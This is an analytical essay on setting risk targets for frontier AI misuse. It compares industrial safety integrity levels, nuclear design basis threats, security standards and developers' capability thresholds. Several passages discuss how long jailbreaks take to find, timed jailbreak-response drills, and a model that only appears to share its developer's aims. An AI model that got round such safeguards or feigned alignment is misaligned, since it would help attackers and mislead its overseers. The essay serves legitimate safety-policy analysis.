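SIL 4 reduces risk by a factor of at most 100,000. If the intent rates are 30 times too high, as the historical record may suggest, the required reduction with the AI model falls to a factor of about 87,000, which is barely within SIL 4.

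Plant engineers would divide such a figure among several layers of protection. Three independent layers that each cut the risk by a factor of 140 would be enough. But skill helps an attacker against every layer, so the layers would not fail independently. If 1% of attackers could defeat all three, the combined reduction could not exceed a factor of 100.

A more basic obstacle is that the risk without the AI model, 0.15%, already exceeds the limit. Perfect safeguards would only reduce the probability from 1.05% to that level, a factor of seven. SIL 1 requires a larger reduction, so no improvement to the model's safeguards could meet this target.

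### Whether the limit can be stretched that far

HSE warned that the benchmark applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam. The epidemic would kill 50,000 times as many people as the accident in the benchmark.

The benchmark also covers only one site. A country with 1,000 sites at the limit would have, on average, one accident killing at least 50 people every five years. It seems harsh to apply a single site's limit to a danger to the whole world. With the combined allowance of 1,000 sites, the limit for the epidemic would be four in a million a year. The risk would then have to be reduced by a factor of about 2,600, which is within SIL 3.

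Other regulators are stricter about large disasters. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the Dutch limit for nuclear plants falls with the square of the number of deaths. Applying that rule from HSE's starting point would raise the required reduction to a factor of about 130 billion. HSE preferred to use expected deaths, noting that research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. The target differs by a factor of 50 million between the most lenient and the strictest of these calculations, far more than the uncertainty in Righetti's probability.

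HSE's separate limits for individuals lead to the opposite conclusion. For a member of the public, HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A 1.05% chance of 2.5 million deaths, spread over about 8 billion people, gives each person a risk of roughly three in a million, which is between the two limits. Without the AI model, the risk is about one in two million, which is broadly acceptable. HSE says that these individual limits rarely decide a case, because concern about the effect on society often matters more. Still, a developer and its critics could cite the same document to support opposite conclusions.

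### Limits on added risk

HSE can order the operator of a plant that poses an intolerable risk to change it or close it. No operator controls the baseline risk of a deliberate epidemic, and a developer can't remove that risk by withholding a model. A developer can at least control the risk its model adds, which makes this marginal risk an attractive basis for a target. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that the idea is widely but inconsistently used.

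Switching to marginal risk still doesn't make HSE's limit achievable. The model in Righetti's scenario adds 0.9 percentage points to the annual risk, which is more than two million times the limit. Safeguards could meet the target only if the limit were also much looser. If a developer could add at most 10% of the baseline, or 0.015% a year, safeguards would have to cut the added risk by a factor of 60, which is within SIL 1. But a 0.015% annual chance of 2.5 million deaths amounts to 375 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.01 for HSE's benchmark accident. And if ten developers each used the full allowance, they would together double the baseline risk.

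Someone therefore has to justify the looser limit openly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) would leave this to regulators acting through democratic processes, and notes that no developer explicitly states how much risk it accepts, expressed as probability multiplied by severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 7% for this part of its framework and recommended that it state a maximum for each kind of risk. Fixing the limit in advance would make it harder for a developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But it would also give the developer a reason to produce low estimates, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges.

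British safety law also has a rule that doesn't need a fixed target. Operators must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by adopting every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. A safeguard that removed a tenth of the added risk in Righetti's scenario would prevent 2,250 expected deaths a year, worth about £3.7 billion. If the added risk were 100 times smaller, the benefit would still be £37 million a year, enough to justify many safeguards. The rule can settle some decisions even if the risk estimate is 100 times too high, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

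### Safety levels without failure rates

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends ALARP for frontier AI. Without it, even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would seem to rule out any release, because the harm is effectively infinite. The paper also suggests that the safety levels developers attach to dangerous capabilities may be analogous to SILs, and it calls for industry standards for the hazards behind those levels, much as ISO 26262 provides for cars.

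The resemblance is limited because a developer's level is based on what the model can do, not on a tolerable risk. A higher level requires stronger protection, but no calculation connects the level to how often harm would occur.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a safety case whose main claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They divide this claim into two hazardous events, one involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and the other a model that only appears to share its developer's aims. For each, the developer must present evidence about controls during development, at release and afterwards. In a simple example, dangerous knowledge enters a model through its training data, and the developer can't remove all of it. Training the model to refuse reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, so the developer adds another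 safeguard and a named person accepts the remaining risk. The approach makes responsibility clear and covers decisions made long before release, but it doesn't give a numerical target. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI.

SILs also have critics within safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues mention "long-standing reservations" and cite a 2001 paper by John McDermid, *Software safety: where's the evidence?* A software developer earns a SIL largely by following prescribed practices, but following them doesn't measure how often the software fails. Torres-Echeverria also reports the criticism that the numbers used to choose a SIL may be educated guesses that give an illusion of accuracy. Teams also reach inconsistent results when they are unclear about how often the initial cause occurs or about their target frequency of harm. Both frequencies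 are even harder to establish for misuse.

### Confidence in the argument

A target also needs a stated level of confidence, because the argument that a system meets the target may be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate a confidence level for the claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline. That claim rests on three others: monitoring detects every such attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five, and the model goes offline within one more.

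Each of the three needs evidence and a reason to trust that evidence, and a further premise connects them to the main claim, making seven components. Multiplying invented confidence levels of 60% to 90% for the components gives only 17% for the whole. For the whole to reach 95%, each component would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could achieve this, and their example is a small fragment of a full safety case.

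Multiplying the components may give too pessimistic a result, because it assumes they are independent. The same staff and budget may support all three tasks, and a quick revision leaves more time to shut the model down. The method also penalises thoroughness, because every extra uncertain claim lowers the result.

But modest confidence limits how small a risk anyone can credibly claim. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in an argument that the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1%, and thinks the chance would be 10% if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. Strengthening the claim from 0.1% to one in a million would still leave about 0.5%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so finding mistakes in it would help more than aiming for a stricter SIL.

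### Targets that testers could check

A target for skilled effort would set the number of hours of work a safeguard must resist from people with given skills, tools and access. The closest equivalent in a plant is the mean time to failure. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without success would show with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours on average. Researchers already measure effort in hours. The title of a 2025 paper by Mrinank Sharma and others on the Constitutional Classifiers system refers to "thousands of hours of red teaming".

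The total number of hours can mislead, because people get better with practice. Three testers who each work for 1,000 hours test a safeguard much harder than 300 testers who each work for ten. A test should therefore include some long attempts, and testers should repeat it when better tools appear. The delay model described earlier could convert the hours into an effect on risk, but the result would hold only until someone published a jailbreak.

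A limit on response time covers that case. The seven days in Barrett and colleagues' example could serve as a target if most attacks take longer. To test whether a developer meets it, an outside team could use an undisclosed jailbreak without warning and time how long the developer takes to notice and block it. The time should be measured from the first use, because attackers won't report themselves. Meeting the deadline in all of 59 drills would show with 95% confidence that the developer meets it at least 95% of the time. This holds only for attacks that resemble the drills, and attackers who use a jailbreak sparingly may be harder to notice.

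A limit on added risk is closest to what society cares about but hardest to verify. Murray and colleagues' method could estimate the added risk, since it calculates risk with and without AI separately. Anterola and colleagues turn such a limit into a target for access. Under their illustrative assumptions, keeping the added cyber harm from one highly capable model below $1 billion a year requires cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the developer offered the model to the public. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year, which restrictions would have to reduce by a factor of 67, within the range of SIL 1. The calculation assumes that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year. If it costs $100 billion, the access target rises to about 7.5%.

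To check the access figure, auditors would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often users evade monitoring, how many accounts are stolen or resold, and how well the developer protects the model from theft. Anterola and colleagues point out that no existing body can compel developers to provide this information for a shared limit. Auditors would also need to know more than the average level of access. If the attackers who get past the checks do ten times as much damage as the average attacker, 1.5% access leaves about $10 billion of added harm, ten times the limit. Auditors would therefore have to test the checks with people as capable as the most damaging attackers.

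## Rules that do without a probability of attack

An auditor who hires skilled testers has to decide how skilled they should be, but doesn't need to know how many equally skilled attackers exist. Regulators and companies have built rules on this principle. The rules describe an attacker, or an ability that would be dangerous in an attacker's hands, and require protection against it, so nobody has to estimate how often attacks will happen. But someone still has to choose which attacker to describe, and that choice usually depends on an unstated judgement about likelihood.

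### The attackers a nuclear site must stop

A design basis threat is a description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to stop. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* describes how to write one. Police, intelligence agencies and regulators first pool what they know about possible attackers' motives, intentions and abilities. They can exclude anyone who could not cause unacceptable radiological harm, and anyone who has neither the motive nor the intention to try. They should not exclude a group just because the existing guards would stop it, since the finished document might then not call for those guards and the operator could later remove them.

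Officials then describe each remaining type of attacker. One real group has to be able to have all the features described, so officials can't combine the worst features of several groups. The IAEA's model form has blanks for the number of people, their funding, weapons and tools, any help from insiders, and whether they are willing to die.

The operator works out how such a group might attack and designs defences that would stop it. Suppose the attackers would need nine minutes to reach their target after setting off an alarm, and guards who could defeat them would arrive in six. If the alarm detects 95% of intrusions, the site stops 95% of these attacks. A plant engineer would say the defences have a probability of failure on demand of 0.05, which is calculated without the demand rate.

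Likelihood comes in earlier, when officials decide which attackers to exclude. Excluding a capable group for lack of motive amounts to assuming that its rate of attacks is close to zero, which is why the IAEA advises caution about doing so. Governments can also adjust the description for policy reasons. They tend to assume stronger attackers when they are being cautious, and may assume weaker ones to limit costs. The state also takes over the main responsibility for stopping attackers above some level of ability. A document that specifies six attackers instead of twelve might therefore reflect intelligence, a budget or a division of labour. Outsiders can't tell which, because governments keep these documents secret. The secrecy does help by keeping the defender's assumptions from the kind of attacker Brown and Cox described, who would read them and choose a different attack.

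The IAEA suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, or sooner if the threat changes. It also lets states design new sites to withstand stronger attackers than current intelligence suggests, because upgrading them later is expensive. This argument is even stronger for open AI models, which cannot be upgraded later.

### Levels defined by the attacker's means

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the computers that control factories and utilities, replaces the description of particular groups with four general levels:

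| Security level | Attacker the system must withstand |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident |
| SL 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems, moderate motivation |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, skills specific to control systems, high motivation |

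The four security levels (SLs) are different from the four safety integrity levels. Like the AVA_VAN classes for smartcards, they contain no frequency. An engineer divides a plant's network into zones, chooses a target level for each zone, and looks up the measures that level requires. For logins, SL 1 requires the system to identify users, SL 2 requires it to identify each person individually, and SL 3 adds a second proof of identity for anyone connecting from an untrusted network. SL 4 requires that second proof on every network.

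The choice of target level depends on who the engineer expects to attack. The definitions also assume that means, resources, skill and motivation rise together. A capable AI model could give the skills listed under SL 3 to someone with few resources and little motivation, a combination that matches no level in the table. A cautious engineer would choose SL 3, but the table doesn't account for the number of such people, which might matter more than their level.

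In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND used a similar scheme for theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND divides attacks into five classes:

| Class of attack | Roughly comparable to | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One capable person for several days | $1,000 |
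| 2. Professional but opportunistic | One capable person for several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3. Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | $1 million |
| 4. Ordinary operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 people for a year | $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of these | 1,000 people for several years | $1 billion |

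Each class of attack has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, at which a developer would probably defeat it. The measures include keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and limiting who can access them. "Probably" has no numerical definition, and the developer still has to decide which class it will face. The same state could belong to class 4 or class 5, depending on how much it wants the model, so a more valuable model may need a higher security level even if no attacker has become more skilled.

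Anthropic openly made a judgement of this kind in 2025. It stopped requiring its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that attackers were more likely to get unguarded access through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees would be capable of theft anyway. It therefore estimated a relative likelihood and a number of people without using figures. The current policy recommends controls on every insider, including the chief executive, for models that could fully automate AI research.

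### Thresholds for what a model can do

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards without an estimate of the probability of harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found them in nine of twelve published policies. Most of the thresholds for weapons also specify whom the model would be helping. The table paraphrases Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and a Google DeepMind threshold that METR quotes. Anthropic (2026) still listed its July policy as current in December.

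| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Develop and use a new weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
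| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a regulated or new one | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional "expected harm at severe scale" | No generative AI |

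None of these thresholds includes a probability. Google DeepMind's comes closest because it uses expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, but it doesn't set a limit on how much extra expected harm is acceptable. The others depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful".

If a model is compared with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, it can't look harmless just because its competitors are equally dangerous. But this comparison doesn't measure how much harm a release would add today. A model that only matched its rivals could cross a threshold based on the 2021 tools and still add almost nothing to the current risk.

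The type of person named in a threshold is also a rough indication of how many people the model could help. Microsoft's levels, as METR quotes them, are medium for some help to a PhD-level expert with a known weapon, high for meaningful help to someone with a science education, and critical for making such a weapon much easier for a low-skilled person. Righetti's estimates fit this order. If a model made an extra 10% of each group able to do the laboratory work for a virus, there would be about 0.0045 more attempts a year by capable biology PhDs, 0.06 by STEM graduates and 0.2 by everyone else. But if people in the last group were 100 times less inclined to try than Righetti assumes, they would add only 0.002 attempts, fewer than the PhDs. Microsoft's order therefore makes sense only if willingness to attack doesn't fall faster than the number of people rises.

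The main advantage of thresholds is speed. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. Estimating how many people would misuse such a model could have taken months.

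OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule the capability out, so the outcome depended on how much doubt it would accept, which the threshold doesn't specify. The rule can also change. It comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI was already rewriting in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's rules matched each capability level to a set of required measures, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of measures for future models too rigid. For known weapons, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This argument requires an estimate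 of a change in probability, though not a numerical one, and thresholds were supposed to avoid such estimates. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but does not guarantee it.

### What the law asks for

According to GovAI, developers' frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The clause METR quotes requires developers to define measurable risk tiers by capability, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may add estimates of risk. Under another clause, Measure 3.4, developers are asked to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so in words, for example by calling an attack "unlikely".

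OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this code. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the "severity and probability of harm" from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the tiers it published describe only what a model can do.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law gives figures for severity but not for probability, so a "material" risk could be one in ten or one in 10,000.

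New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so courts would have had to decide how much risk is unreasonable. Amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. Neither state requires a numerical probability.

### Where to put the estimate

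Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should estimate probabilities but not base each release directly on them. Under a risk threshold, for example, a model might not be allowed to add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on the latter for decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately set the limits on risk, and that these limits could play a more direct role if estimates improved.

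Righetti's figures can show how this would work. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic. If the model enabled an extra 1% of the world's 20 million STEM graduates, or 200,000 people, to do the laboratory work, it would add about 0.04 percentage points under Righetti's other inputs. The capability threshold would then be an uplift of 2.5 percentage points among STEM graduates, ignoring the other groups and any rise in intent.

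If the rate of intent is 30 times lower, as the historical record may suggest, the threshold becomes 75 points. A model could then enable most of the world's science graduates to make a virus without exceeding it. The uncertainty about intent now affects the threshold instead of the release decision. Even the 2.5-point threshold would be hard to use, because the results of Hong and colleagues' trial were consistent with an increase of up to seven points.

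There is still good reason to make the estimate at the earlier stage, because a regulator can take a year over it, publish the reasoning and settle on a threshold before anyone knows which company's model will reach it first. The developer then only has to run a test, which others can repeat. But the threshold will be wrong if the number of attackers or society's defences change and nobody recalculates it.

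SaferAI's Murray and colleagues object that developers' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities alone, which are "only the source of risk". Such thresholds can leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how an attack leads to harm. They can also miss two abilities that seem tolerable separately but are dangerous together. Murray and colleagues point to American aviation rules, which limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

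The comparison with aviation doesn't show that anyone could enforce a similar limit on misuse, because aviation has a long record of flights and failures, and engine parts don't fail deliberately. Murray and colleagues cite Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's paper as a source of risk thresholds, and both groups want capability tests connected to an estimate of harm, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks. SaferAI is more confident that such estimates can already inform decisions about releasing a model. Its objection applies most strongly to thresholds that developers chose without calculating risk.

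### One release under six rules

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model on its own servers. In a trial, the model raised the share of STEM graduates who could do the laboratory work by eight percentage points. It gives experts no help with new weapons, but it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended companies. A novice needs two weeks to get past its safeguards. The developer's security would probably stop a criminal gang from stealing the weights, but not a state.

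| Rule | What it would require |
|---|---|
| A design basis threat of two science graduates with $30,000 and a year to spend | Much stronger safeguards, because the pair would have fifty weeks left after defeating the current ones |
| IEC 62443 | Nothing from the developer, though factories and utilities might have to move from SL 2 to SL 3 |
| RAND's security levels | Nothing more if gangs are the likely thieves, or SL4 if states are |
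| Anthropic's thresholds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for known weapons, but nothing for cyberattacks, which have no threshold of their own |
| OpenAI's tiers | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level, for both biology and cyberattacks |
| A limit of 0.1 percentage points on the added yearly chance of an epidemic | Safeguards that cut the added risk to about a third, or none if intent is 30 times lower |

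The rules disagree partly because they protect different things. RAND's levels cover only theft, and a state might steal this model for its commercial value even if it had no interest in making a virus. IEC 62443 makes the possible victims pay for the defence. The victims could reasonably accept paying when a threat has many sources, but they might object if one company's release had caused the threat.

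The same safeguards can meet the risk limit and fail the design basis threat. Suppose the developer improves its safeguards so that they take three months to defeat, and that attackers' persistence and chances of success are as in the earlier toy example with 100 attempts a year. The added risk falls by about three quarters, which meets the limit. The safeguards still fail the design basis threat, because two graduates with a year to spend would have nine months left after defeating them. The results differ because the risk limit averages over everyone who might try, most of whom give up early, while the design basis threat covers only the two graduates.

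If the developer published the weights instead, nobody would need to steal them, and there would be almost no delay. The design basis threat and both companies' thresholds would still require safeguards, which nobody can enforce on a downloaded model. Under the risk limit, the decision would depend on the rate of intent. The model would add about 0.32 percentage points a year at Righetti's rate, which is three times the limit, but only about 0.01 at a rate 30 times lower, which would allow the developer to publish.
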